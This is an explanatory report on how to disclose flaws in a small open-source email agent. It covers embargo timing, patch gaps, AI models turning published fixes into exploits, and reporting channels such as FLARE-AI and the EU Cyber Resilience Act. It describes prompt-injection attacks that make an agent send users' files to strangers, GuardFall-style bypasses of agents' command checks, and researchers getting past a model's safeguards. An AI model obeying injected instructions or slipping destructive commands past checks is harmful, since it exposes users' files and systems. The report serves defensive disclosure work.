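Never publishing could, in principle, work better than an immediate warning. If every user gave up Mailhand after a year anyway, it would work better only if attackers needed more than about three years, on average, to find the weakness. That seems very unlikely for an attack as well known as indirect injection.

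The model's biggest omission is the intensity of attacks. It counts a day when one criminal knows about a flaw the same as a day when thousands of people have working code. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes how bad the second kind of day can be. At the end of August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws that had been public for four days. The first break-in came within four hours. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The final total was 395 organisations, half of them schools.

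Mailhand's users are harder to attack in bulk because their computers don't show up in an internet scan. But someone with an email that exploits the flaw and a long list of addresses could still send it to everyone on the list. The model also leaves out people who never update, rushed fixes that break something, and users who switch a feature off but turn it back on because they miss it.

### How soon does someone else find the flaw?

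The case for an embargo depends heavily on the rediscovery rate r, which AI has probably raised. In May 2026, the embargo on the Linux flaw Dirty Frag collapsed within hours. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) notes that Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the bugs involved nine hours after Hyunwoo Kim did. If nine hours were the average time to rediscovery, a three-day private fix would give 12.6 days of exposure, less than half a day better than the 13 days from immediate publication.

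Nine hours is probably not typical. A related flaw had become public about a week earlier, so many people were already examining that part of Linux. Chen also reported the bug rather than attacking anyone with it.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI that provides better evidence. The researchers gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, six recent versions of the Firefox browser and asked it to build attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released. The attacks also had to escape the restricted process in which Firefox displays web pages. According to the Russian news report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), the model did this by rediscovering the same unpublished flaw each time. So people who use the same model on the same code may well find the same flaws,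 and a finder who used a popular tool should assume that others could soon find the flaw too.

A long embargo can still hold. Wiz Research reported two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites, on 24 August 2026. In the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the PHP team acknowledged the reports four weeks later and planned to release the fix on 21 October, but the details leaked before then. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before disclosure. Until then, apparently nobody had attacked for more than seven weeks, even though PHP is a far more attractive target than Mailhand. At r = 0.02, a secret has about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, so the case is consistent with the model's rate or a lower one.

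Some widely quoted figures are of little use for estimating r. Google's mean time to exploit, for instance, has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, which means exploitation now comes a week before the patch on average. But the average covers only flaws that attackers used, so the finder of a new flaw in Mailhand can't infer from it how likely it is that someone else already knows of the flaw.

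For the bank-statement email, r is probably very high, since attackers already know the general route. As r grows, the private total approaches F + 1/u, and the time saved by secrecy approaches zero.

### When a public fix ends the embargo

A maintainer who keeps a report secret can still reveal the flaw by fixing it in public. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Attackers have long studied code changes to find flaws, but this used to take skill and days or weeks of work.

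Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, ran into this problem in August 2026 while fixing a flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to send and receive web pages. An attacker could read files outside the folder a server was meant to share by putting encoded characters in a web address. The library removed dangerous parts of the address before decoding it, so it missed the encoded ones.

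*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw reported privately by a finder who had used Claude Fable. Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for similar problems. Claude refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote a working attack in under a minute. He then made the proposed fix public so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his website's logs showed requests that matched the flaw.

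He concludes that automated systems are watching public repositories, which is plausible, but the logs don't prove it. Scanners have tried encoded addresses like these on ordinary web servers for years, and he doesn't say how many such requests arrive on a normal day. His own experiment is stronger evidence, since a vague hint and a widely available model were enough to produce an attack.

In the OCaml case, the advisory that CIRCL (2026) reproduces dates the report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August, which left a patch gap of six days. Under the model's illustrative rates, three days of secrecy followed by those six days gives 16.1 days of exposure. Keeping the fix private until the release on the ninth day would have reduced that to 10.8. OCaml had far more help than Mailhand has, including a security team with seven members at the end of 2025. But Mailhand's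 maintainer could avoid the gap by preparing the fix in a private copy of the repository and publishing the code and the new version together.

Hiding a security fix among ordinary changes no longer works well. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 recognised Mozilla's security fixes even though Mozilla describes them as routine improvements until they ship. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions, each costing about $1,000 and taking 12 to 48 hours. jefftk showed the Dirty Frag fix to three models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it as one when given the full commit. Given only the changed lines, one classified it as a security patch with certainty, one rated that likely and one rated it unlikely. He ran each test once and had no ordinary changes for comparison, so the result only illustrates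 what is possible.

jefftk thinks the public fix ended the Dirty Frag embargo. Kim had told a closed list of Linux security engineers what the flaw could do, while the fix went ahead in public without explanation. Somebody outside the list saw the change, understood it and said so publicly. The Decoder instead emphasises that other people had found the same class of flaw independently. Both could have happened, but a solo maintainer can only prevent a public fix from revealing the flaw, not independent discovery.

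Several other findings from 2026 point the same way:

- *Aftershock* (2026) reports that AI agents can build attacks from known Linux kernel flaws for hundreds of dollars each.
- Google found a tool that attackers had built to analyse patches and generate attacks from them, according to Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*.
- Madhavapeddy cites the Python notebook program marimo, where the first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory although nobody had published attack code. Langflow, a tool for building agents, had 20 hours.

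Epoch AI's researchers spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. But an agent like Mailhand is far simpler than either browser, and a model would need very little effort to exploit its approval bug. Safeguards on the models won't help much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got round GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but anyone can download GLM 5.3 and repeat the test.

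This speed matters more for the days after a release than for the embargo itself. If attackers need d days to turn a fix into an attack, the average user's exposure after the release is:

e^(−ud)/u

When attackers needed 30 days to exploit a flaw and users took ten days on average to update, average exposure was only half a day, because nearly everyone had the fix before the attacks began. If attackers need only two days, average exposure is 8.2 days, and if they can attack immediately, it is ten. Schneier (2026) says the time available for patching has now shrunk to "immediately".

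A maintainer can therefore gain more from faster updates than from a better-chosen embargo. If Mailhand has no updater and its users take 200 days on average to install a new version, a three-day private fix leaves them exposed for 200.1 days and immediate publication for 203, so the embargo makes little difference. If an updater cuts the average to three days, the embargo nearly halves the exposure, from 6 days to 3.1. Madhavapeddy notes that Google can push small updates straight to Chrome, whereas OCaml's developers don't control the programs that use their code. Mailhand is closer to Chrome in this respect.

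### How long should the private period be?

A maintainer who answers promptly and expects to finish within days should normally get those days. The decision is harder when the fix is repeatedly delayed. Private fixes can be slow even for important software. At one point in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with a restricted model, people had confirmed more than 1,500 critical bugs and patched almost 100 of them, according to Risky Bulletin. Some of the rest had probably only just reached their maintainers, but the ratio still suggests that a finder can't assume a private report will lead to a quick fix.

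In response to the flood of AI-assisted reports, Stanley (2026) told an open-source security mailing list that he would keep reminding his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful about putting embargoed details into shared AI services. He also noted an objection to assuming that an AI-found flaw is no longer secret. The objection is that running these models takes time and money, and someone with enough of both can find any vulnerability.

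Greg (2026), replying on the same list, doubted that dropping embargoes would help, since the maintainer would have just as many bugs to fix and more interruptions while fixing them. Because urgent public alarms are so disruptive, he wanted to reserve them for real emergencies. His warning is fair for a project like Mailhand, because in the model publication helps only when it makes the fix arrive sooner. Questions from strangers can't speed up a maintainer who is already working on the approval bug every evening, and they may slow the work down.

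On the other hand, jefftk argues that a long embargo makes a flaw seem less urgent than it is and limits who can help fix it. He favours very short embargoes that become shorter over time, and he expects AI to speed up defenders enough to make such short embargoes useful. That seems right for a flaw with a simple fix. But AI can write the code for Mailhand's approval step much faster than one person can check that the new version still works for 10,000 people.

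Waiting for a CVE identifier is a poor reason to extend an embargo. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from online storage. In comments Willison quotes, he says GitHub used to assign identifiers in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August 2026. He releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the notes instead of waiting. If Mailhand's maintainer fixed the approval bug in three days and then held the release for another 24 days to get an identifier, average exposure would rise from 10.1 to 16.1 days. The cohttp flaw was also made public before it had an identifier, which vuln.today dates to nine days after the release.

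### Bargury's argument against private reports of every injection

The arguments so far concern fixable flaws. Michael Bargury, the researcher who reconstructed the Cline break-in, thinks private reporting is the wrong starting point for prompt injection. His essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* starts from the premise that prompt injection can't be fixed. If a vendor blocks one prompt, researchers will find another, often on the same day, so announcing that the first one is "fixed" gives users a false sense of safety.

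Bargury considers the underlying risk a design choice. An agent can do anything for an attacker who takes control of it that it can do for its user, so every vendor has to choose between power and safety. Users live with that choice and deserve to know about it. Bargury sees a successful injection as a demonstration of the risk and doubts people will take the risk seriously without vivid examples. He still supports disclosure to vendors when they have made a mistake they can correct, but wants such reports to address the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

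He suggests treating injections like malware. Any general-purpose computer can run malicious programs, and security companies quickly publish each new one, or at least its hash, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability. A hash is a short code computed from the file that lets other people recognise an exact copy.

Much of this is persuasive when applied to Mailhand. Suppose a finder reports the bank-statement email privately and the maintainer adds a filter for its wording. If both then announce that the flaw is fixed, 10,000 people will believe that strangers can no longer get at their files. They would be better off with no announcement, because some might then have remained cautious.

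The malware comparison also shows a problem with the argument. A hash lets defenders recognise a malicious file without letting anyone run it, but an injection has no equivalent. A hash of the bank-statement email would fail to match if the attacker changed one word, and anyone could copy and send the email itself.

An attack's wording also greatly affects its chance of success. Wu and colleagues' disguised emails worked at least nine times as often as older attacks. So keeping the attack text private can protect people even when everyone knows about the general risk. Attackers may write something just as effective, or have a model write it, but this takes some effort and many won't bother.

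As a rough adjustment to the model, suppose that publishing the exact email makes attacks nine times as effective as publishing only a warning. The 50 days that users need to respond would then do as much harm as 450 days with only the warning. That is worse than the 365 days from a year's silence followed by a warning without the text. An immediate warning without the text is still much better than either, at 50 days.

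Evidence about conventional flaws supports withholding working attacks for a while. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public attack code within 48 hours of the code's release, with the fastest attack beginning after 35 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median of 80 days from a CVE record to known exploitation. However, the two figures count from different events, and CrowdStrike's may mainly reflect flaws it had seen attackers use. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an obscure agent, but ready-made code clearly saves attackers work.

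Bargury could fairly object that vague warnings don't change anyone's behaviour, so the finder could publish a video of Mailhand forwarding a made-up bank statement, with the contents of the email blurred. Most home users would learn more from that than from reading the injection.

### GuardFall and embargoes across many projects

Some flaws appear in many separate projects because their developers made the same mistake. GuardFall, published on 30 June 2026, is an example. The security company Adversa AI examined 11 popular open-source agents that can run shell commands. It found that in ten of them, an attacker who controlled some text the agent read could get a destructive command past the agent's defences.

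Adversa AI's *GuardFall* traces the problem to a mismatch. Many agents check the text of a command against a list of dangerous patterns, but the shell rewrites the text before running it, so a command can look harmless to the check and still do damage. People who work with shells have known about this for decades. The ten agents didn't all fail in the same way, though:

- Three had a check of this kind that was easy to defeat.
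- Two had a better check that missed certain cases.
- The others had no automatic check, or relied on a sandbox that users could switch off.

The attacks also required the model to follow the hidden instructions and the agent to be running without human approval or outside its sandbox. Adversa AI's testers used only one model for their live attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused blunt requests but often accepted the same command as part of a routine task. One agent, Continue, resisted most of the tricks in its normal mode but was much more vulnerable when set to run automatically.

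An embargo for GuardFall would have had to cover ten projects with different designs and release schedules. Suppose each maintainer takes ten days on average to prepare a fix, with the same steady daily chance of finishing that the model uses for updates. On average, the first fix would be ready after about one day and the last after about 29. If the first project releases its fix immediately, attackers can study the change and try the same attack on the other nine. If everyone waits for the last, users of the quickest project wait four weeks for a fix that is already finished. Each extra participant could also leak the details, and some of the ten projects had a missing safeguard rather than a bug, so their maintainers might never agree that there was anything to fix.

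A fixed publication date would at least stop the slowest project from delaying the others. Adversa AI does not say whether it warned the maintainers first or gave them a date. It named the agents and published test cases that other developers can run on their own.

Mailhand's approval bug closely resembles the mistakes in GuardFall, but a survey of the most popular agents would never include Mailhand. Hundreds of little-known projects may have similar checks, and no finder could privately contact them all, so their maintainers can learn about the problem only from a public account. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could rebuild Continue's defence in two days. A volunteer working evenings might need a few weeks, during which attackers would have the same account.

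Private arrangements for sharing fixes tend to leave out small open-source projects. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes companies that collect AI-discovered flaws, develop fixes under embargo and deliver them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public. The companies argue that attackers can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, which the Firefox experiment supports. But somebody who uses Mailhand at home won't subscribe, so a longer embargo of this kind would protect other people while leaving that user exposed for longer.

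When many projects share a flaw, a finder could privately contact those where it is confirmed, set one date for all of them, and publish the general mistake and its remedy on that date. Trail of Bits, a security company, took a related approach with a different way of bypassing agents' approval steps. Its *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains the design mistake with examples from three popular agents, but leaves them unnamed because disclosure to their developers was still under way. Other developers could check their own work at once. However, users of the three agents couldn't tell that the warning applied to them, and a determined attacker could test the popular agents one by one.

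### Publishing the risk, the affected setup and the working attack

A finder can publish the risk, the affected setup and the working attack at different times. The risk is what could happen to the user, the affected setup is the combination of version and settings that makes it possible, and the working attack is the text or code that causes it. The best timing depends on the class of flaw.

| Information | Bank-statement email | Approval bug |
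|---|---|---|
| Risk | Warn users early that a stranger's email could make Mailhand send out their files | Publish with the fixed version |
| Affected setup | Publish with the warning: copies that can read mail, open files and send without confirmation | Publish with the fixed version: every version before 1.4.2 |
| Working attack | Send it to the maintainer, and keep it private at least until most users have a safer version | Send it to the maintainer, and publish it later if it helps others to test their software |

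The early warning suits the email because users can act on it and attackers learn little they couldn't guess. It should name the settings to change, since a user who hears only that "AI agents carry risks" has no reason to disconnect anything.

The same warning about the approval bug could be dangerous. Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp suggests that a sentence such as "Mailhand's approval step has a serious flaw" might be enough for somebody's agent to find the flaw. In an older experiment that he cites, from 2024, Fang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public descriptions but only 7% without them. Current models need much less help, so even a short description of an ordinary bug can amount to publishing it. If the fix is only days away, the finder should say nothing until it is out.

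For the email, the finder still has to decide whether to give the maintainer time to add a confirmation step before warning users. Suppose the step takes 14 days to build. Warned users switch the feature off at a rate of 0.02 per day, and once the new version is out, they also install it at 0.1 per day. An immediate warning gives 18.5 days of exposure. Waiting for the new version gives 10.1 days if attackers find the weakness at the model's rate of 0.02 per day, but 22.3 if they already know about it. The general attack is so widely known that 22.3 is probably closer to the truth, though an announcement that names Mailhand could also attract attackers who had never heard of it. Waiting several days seems reasonable if the maintainer is actively building the step, but waiting months does not.

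Withholding the working attack also makes it harder for other developers to test their defences, because they need realistic examples and a solo maintainer may not know how to write them. Adversa AI recommends that developers run its GuardFall tests before every release, which they couldn't do if the company had kept the tests private. Those tests check ordinary code, and a finder can publish tests of that kind once the affected projects have had time to respond. For an injection, the finder could replace the bank statement with a harmless dummy file, but an attacker could still reuse the persuasive wording. It would be safer to share that text privately with maintainers of similar agents, and to publish only how often it worked, on which model and with which settings.

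## Which other reporting procedures and legal duties apply or are proposed?

Someone who finds the bank-statement email can report it to Mailhand's maintainer and request a CVE identifier. Other agents that read mail probably have the same weakness, and their developers may never hear about it. Researchers have built a reporting system for AI flaws that accepts problems with no fix and is meant to send one report to many organisations. The European Union also requires some reporting, mainly from those who earn money from their software.

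### FLARE-AI and earlier proposals

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website where anyone can write a report about an AI system and choose who receives it. Longpre and colleagues presented it at a machine learning conference in 2026, and a public demo was running by 1 July.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) traces the roughly two years of proposals and trials that led up to the demo. Researchers first argued that people who test AI systems in good faith need legal protection, and that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security ones. They then tried these ideas with hundreds of testers at the DEF CON security conference. Participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do, had to support their reports with statistically valid evidence, and could take disputes to an independent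 panel. A similar panel could decide whether the bank-statement email counts as a flaw, although a volunteer project would struggle to find people to serve on it.

A 2024 workshop called for standard reports and better ways to share them. In the 2025 paper that followed, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and his co-authors named three obstacles: AI has no culture of reporting flaws, there are few channels for reporting them, and outside testers have no legal protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises their remedies. Testers would follow a checklist, AI companies would protect responsible researchers and pay "flaw bounties", and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* adds that the team planned a prototype website, which is now FLARE-AI.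 CERT/CC now does part of the work proposed for the Disclosure Coordination Center.

### What the form records

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This extends the CERT guide's definition of a vulnerability to a wider range of policies. It covers both the bank-statement email and the hidden line that makes Mailhand describe a scam as a genuine bill, even if nobody has a fix for them.

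A finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because merely possessing or sending the material can be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. For the bank-statement email, the finder would answer no, yes and no, since attackers could use the flaw but it hasn't hurt anyone as far as the finder knows.

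The form has only six required fields and up to 30 in total. The required information identifies the reporter, the system, the type of flaw and its effects, and includes a description and a date, though contact details are optional. By comparison, OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields and MITRE's form for attacks on AI has 53. Here is how part of a Mailhand report might look, with an invented test result:

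| Information | Entry for the bank-statement email | Equivalent in a CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mailhand 1.4.2, with the name and version of the model it called | Product and version; the model only if the description mentions it |
| Policy violated | Users expect the assistant not to send their files to strangers | None |
| Test results | Worked in 3 of 20 attempts | None; CVSS rates attack complexity only as high or low |
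| People affected | Mailhand's users, and anyone named in their documents | None |
| Severity | Separate ratings for individuals and for society | Usually a CVSS score |
| Publication plan | Warn users within 30 days and withhold the email's text | None |

The policy field matters most for a design weakness. Longpre and colleagues give a sample report about an attack that extracted part of an OpenAI model. In its policy field, they entered an "implicit expectation" that the model's internals would stay private. The person who found the Mailhand flaw could likewise state what users expect, even though the maintainer never documented a boundary around outgoing mail.

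A FLARE-AI report can't replace a CVE record, because it goes to chosen recipients and the site has no procedure for publishing it. No scanner would match it to an installed copy of Mailhand. Longpre and colleagues designed the reports to be converted into the format that CVE requests need, and they list prompt injection among the flaws suited to this.

The CNA would still have to decide whether the flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has proposed a draft manual for assigning these identifiers to flaws in agents. CNAs follow the CVE Program's rules, so the draft can influence how they read those rules but can't oblige them to accept the Mailhand report. A CVE board member warned about this kind of outside guidance in 2024.

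### Who receives a report

Finders often have to report the same flaw many times. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. With FLARE-AI, the finder writes one report and the site suggests recipients based on its contents. If the report names a model, the suggestions include that model's developer and relevant security agencies, coordinators and databases. The finder chooses who receives the report and can also download it without sending it. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so an attacker who broke into the site would not find a store of unfixed flaws.

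Most of this delivery system was unfinished at launch. In July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and for the rest, the demo produced a list of recipients and a file to download.

CERT/CC has the most developed connection to FLARE-AI. It can receive FLARE-AI reports through VINCE, its existing system for coordinating disclosure. Its staff review each report and contact the affected developers if they think it justified, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that someone who finds a problem in one product usually isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. CERT/CC's staff could check this for agents that read mail.

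This system suits Mailhand poorly. The company that trained its model would be an obvious recipient for a report, but it can't add a confirmation step to Mailhand. The maintainer can add one but is unlikely to be on a list of established AI developers, so the finder would still need to contact the maintainer directly or rely on CERT/CC to do it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect to the system.

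Easier reporting could also mean more work for maintainers. Security researchers warned the team that reports with only slightly different prompts could flood recipients, and suggested using software that recognises similar reports even when the wording differs. Without such software, 20 versions of the bank-statement email could arrive as 20 reports, each sent to several organisations.

FLARE-AI has had little testing. In the summer of 2025, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They encountered unclear terms, missing "unknown" options and no place to explain uploaded files. The team fixed these problems, which probably made the form easier to use. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and the sessions don't show what happens when a report reaches an overworked volunteer.

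Transluce, an AI evaluation group, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if, among other conditions, a specific and feasible technical fix exists. The group normally gives developers advance notice of these vulnerabilities, and it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Under both this policy and the CVE rules, the treatment of the Mailhand flaw would depend largely on whether the finder reported the model's obedience to injected instructions or Mailhand's default of sending without asking.

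### Incident databases

An incident database collects cases in which an AI system has caused harm. The best-known is the AI Incident Database, and its *Incident 1680* covers the unauthorised release of Cline. The entry brings together five accounts, including Khan's post, analyses by two security companies and Cline's explanation. It also lists the systems involved and who was allegedly harmed.

Such an entry is useful to someone designing a new agent because it shows how a prompt injection, a poisoned cache and a stolen key worked in sequence, whereas a CVE record describes one product's flaw.

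But the entry could not have protected the people who installed the bad version. It dates the incident to 17 February 2026, 58 days after Cline set up the vulnerable sorting agent. Cline replaced the release about eight hours after it appeared, so almost everyone who would download it had done so before anyone could write an account for the database to collect.

Unpublicized thefts may never appear in the AI Incident Database, which normally accepts only incidents that someone has reported elsewhere. It makes an exception for "variants", which have the same causes, harms and AI system as a known case. If the bank-statement email led to a theft from a Mailhand user and no journalist or researcher wrote about it, that theft would have no entry, so later ones could not be added as variants. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts flaws before they cause harm, but a home user is no more likely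 to consult it than to check Mailhand's GitHub page.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the European Union. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability in their product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it on someone's system without permission. They also have to report severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as an attacker putting malicious code into its updates. The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

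| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Even when no fix exists, the manufacturer must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them instead. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to cover the bank-statement email. The manufacturer can delay the final report on an exploited vulnerability until there is a fix or mitigation, but it can't delay the first two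 reports.

The Act's introductory text exempts flaws discovered in good-faith testing from compulsory notification, so a finder's private report doesn't start the deadline for notifying the authorities. Even if the duties had applied to Cline in January 2026, Khan's first email would not have obliged the company to notify them. The unauthorised release in February would have been a much clearer case for notification.

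The duties also depend on what the manufacturer knows. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that manufacturers must report the exploited flaws they learn about, even in products they no longer support, but don't have to search their old products for them. This leaves a large gap in reporting for an agent on home computers, where a theft can easily go unnoticed.

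### Unpaid maintainers and open-source stewards

The maintainer of Mailhand's free version has no duty to report under the Act. The Act defines a manufacturer as a person or organisation that develops a product and markets it under its own name, even free of charge, but the rules cover only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's introductory text says that providing open-source software its manufacturer doesn't monetise should not count as a commercial activity. Someone who only contributes code to another person's project is also exempt.

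Donations don't change this if the maintainer isn't trying to make a profit. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) gives the same interpretation. Accepting donations that exceed the cost of developing and providing the software could count as commercial activity, as could charging more than cost for technical support.

The Act has a separate category for open-source stewards, organisations, including some foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, and authorities can't fine them for breaking the rules. A steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, so a solo maintainer acting as a private individual doesn't qualify. The foundation planned for OpenClaw might qualify, since companies use OpenClaw in production, but that would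 depend on the foundation's role.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act, including a section on open source, on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance confirms freely available open-source software is generally outside the Act unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity. The guidance isn't legally binding, but national authorities will probably follow it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed since its adoption, so a maintainer who may be covered should check the latest text. Orrick still gave the same two starting dates in September 2026.

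### If the maintainer sells a hosted version

If Mailhand's maintainer starts charging customers €5 a month to run the agent on a server so they don't have to install it, the Act may apply, depending on how the service works and what the fee is for.

If customers install a Mailhand phone app that can't work without the server, the maintainer is probably a manufacturer. The app is a commercial product, and the Act treats the server software it needs as part of that product. If customers use only a website, the service may fall outside the Act, because cloud services come under a different EU law unless a product needs them to work. That law generally covers medium-sized and larger companies, so a one-person web service could be exempt from both sets of reporting duties, even though it would hold the same mail as the app.

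A fee that only covers the cost of running the service should not by itself make the service commercial. Five euros might be close to that cost if the maintainer pays for a server and a commercial model. If the maintainer hopes to live on the income, the exception no longer applies.

The free version could also lose its exemption. The Act counts an intention to monetise as a sign of commercial activity, for example when a manufacturer offers a software platform through which it sells other services. If the free Mailhand has an "upgrade to hosting" button on every screen, an authority could argue that it exists partly to sell the hosting service. The maintainer has a better case if the free version and the hosting service are largely separate.

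If the app is covered and a customer proves to the maintainer at 8 p.m. on Monday that a criminal used the bank-statement email to steal files, the early warning is due by 8 p.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 8 p.m. on Thursday. The maintainer must also tell customers. If the maintainer releases a confirmation step the following Monday, the final report is due within 14 days of that release. Someone with another job could meet these deadlines, but the early warning would take up most of Monday evening, the only free evening before it is due.

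Under the Act, authorities can't fine microenterprises or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, but this exemption doesn't cover the 72-hour deadline. The national teams also have to offer these businesses a helpdesk. A maintainer outside the EU has the same duties if the product is on the EU market, and may have to report to the country where most of the product's EU users live.

From December 2027 the app would also need secure default settings, free security updates and a policy for coordinated disclosure. The manufacturer normally has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. An app already on the market before December 2027 would come under these wider rules only after a substantial modification. Fixing the approval bug wouldn't normally count as one, but adding payments to an email assistant probably would.

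The requirement for secure defaults could do more than the reporting duties to address the bank-statement email. An authority could reasonably ask why an app that reads strangers' mail sends files without confirmation. Separate EU liability rules let people claim compensation for damage caused by a defective product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a lack of security updates. A maintainer might decide that €5 a month isn't worth the risk of liability.

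### Legal protection for people who report flaws

Testing software without permission can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution, depending on the country. The risk is small for someone who installs Mailhand on their own computer and attacks their own mailbox. It is greater for the hosted version, because the tester would be attacking someone else's server and might reach other customers' mail.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives finders only limited help. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national team or ENISA, which must protect the information. Reporting alone doesn't create new obligations for the finder or increase their liability, but it doesn't excuse how they found the flaw. The Act encourages but does not require EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. It is unclear whether these provisions cover a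 report about the free Mailhand, because the Act as a whole applies only to commercial products.

In the United States, copyright exemptions permit some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. Their reporting system lets finders stay anonymous, which may protect them from retaliation but makes it harder for the maintainer to ask questions. They also changed a label on the form from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first version sounded as if the finder were admitting wrongdoing, and while the new label may reassure finders, it gives them no legal protection.

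Mailhand's maintainer could promise on the project's security page not to take legal action against anyone who tests in good faith with their own accounts and made-up data and reports what they find. This would cost nothing, although for a paid service the maintainer should ask a lawyer to check the wording. The promise can't bind a prosecutor, the user's email provider or the company that runs the model, whose terms may forbid sending hostile prompts to the model.

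### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Accepts a flaw with no fix? | Can one person use it? | Does it reach users? | Does it protect good-faith reporters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Yes, but a small project may not be among the recipients | Only if a recipient warns them | Allows anonymity, with no legal protection |
| CVE record | Yes | Yes, usually through GitHub | Mainly organisations with scanners | No legal protection |
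| AI Incident Database | Yes, usually after harm has occurred | Yes, if someone has published an account | Only people who look | Allows anonymity, with no legal protection |
| EU compulsory reporting | Yes, once an attacker has used it | Yes, but the deadlines are hard to meet | Yes, the manufacturer must inform them | Reporting doesn't in itself increase liability |
| EU voluntary reporting | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Confidential handling, but no immunity for the testing |

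All five can handle a flaw that has no fix, so the bank-statement email can be recorded even though nobody can patch the model. Reaching users is much harder. Only the EU's compulsory procedure requires anyone to tell them, and it doesn't cover the free version of Mailhand or a flaw that no attacker is known to have used.
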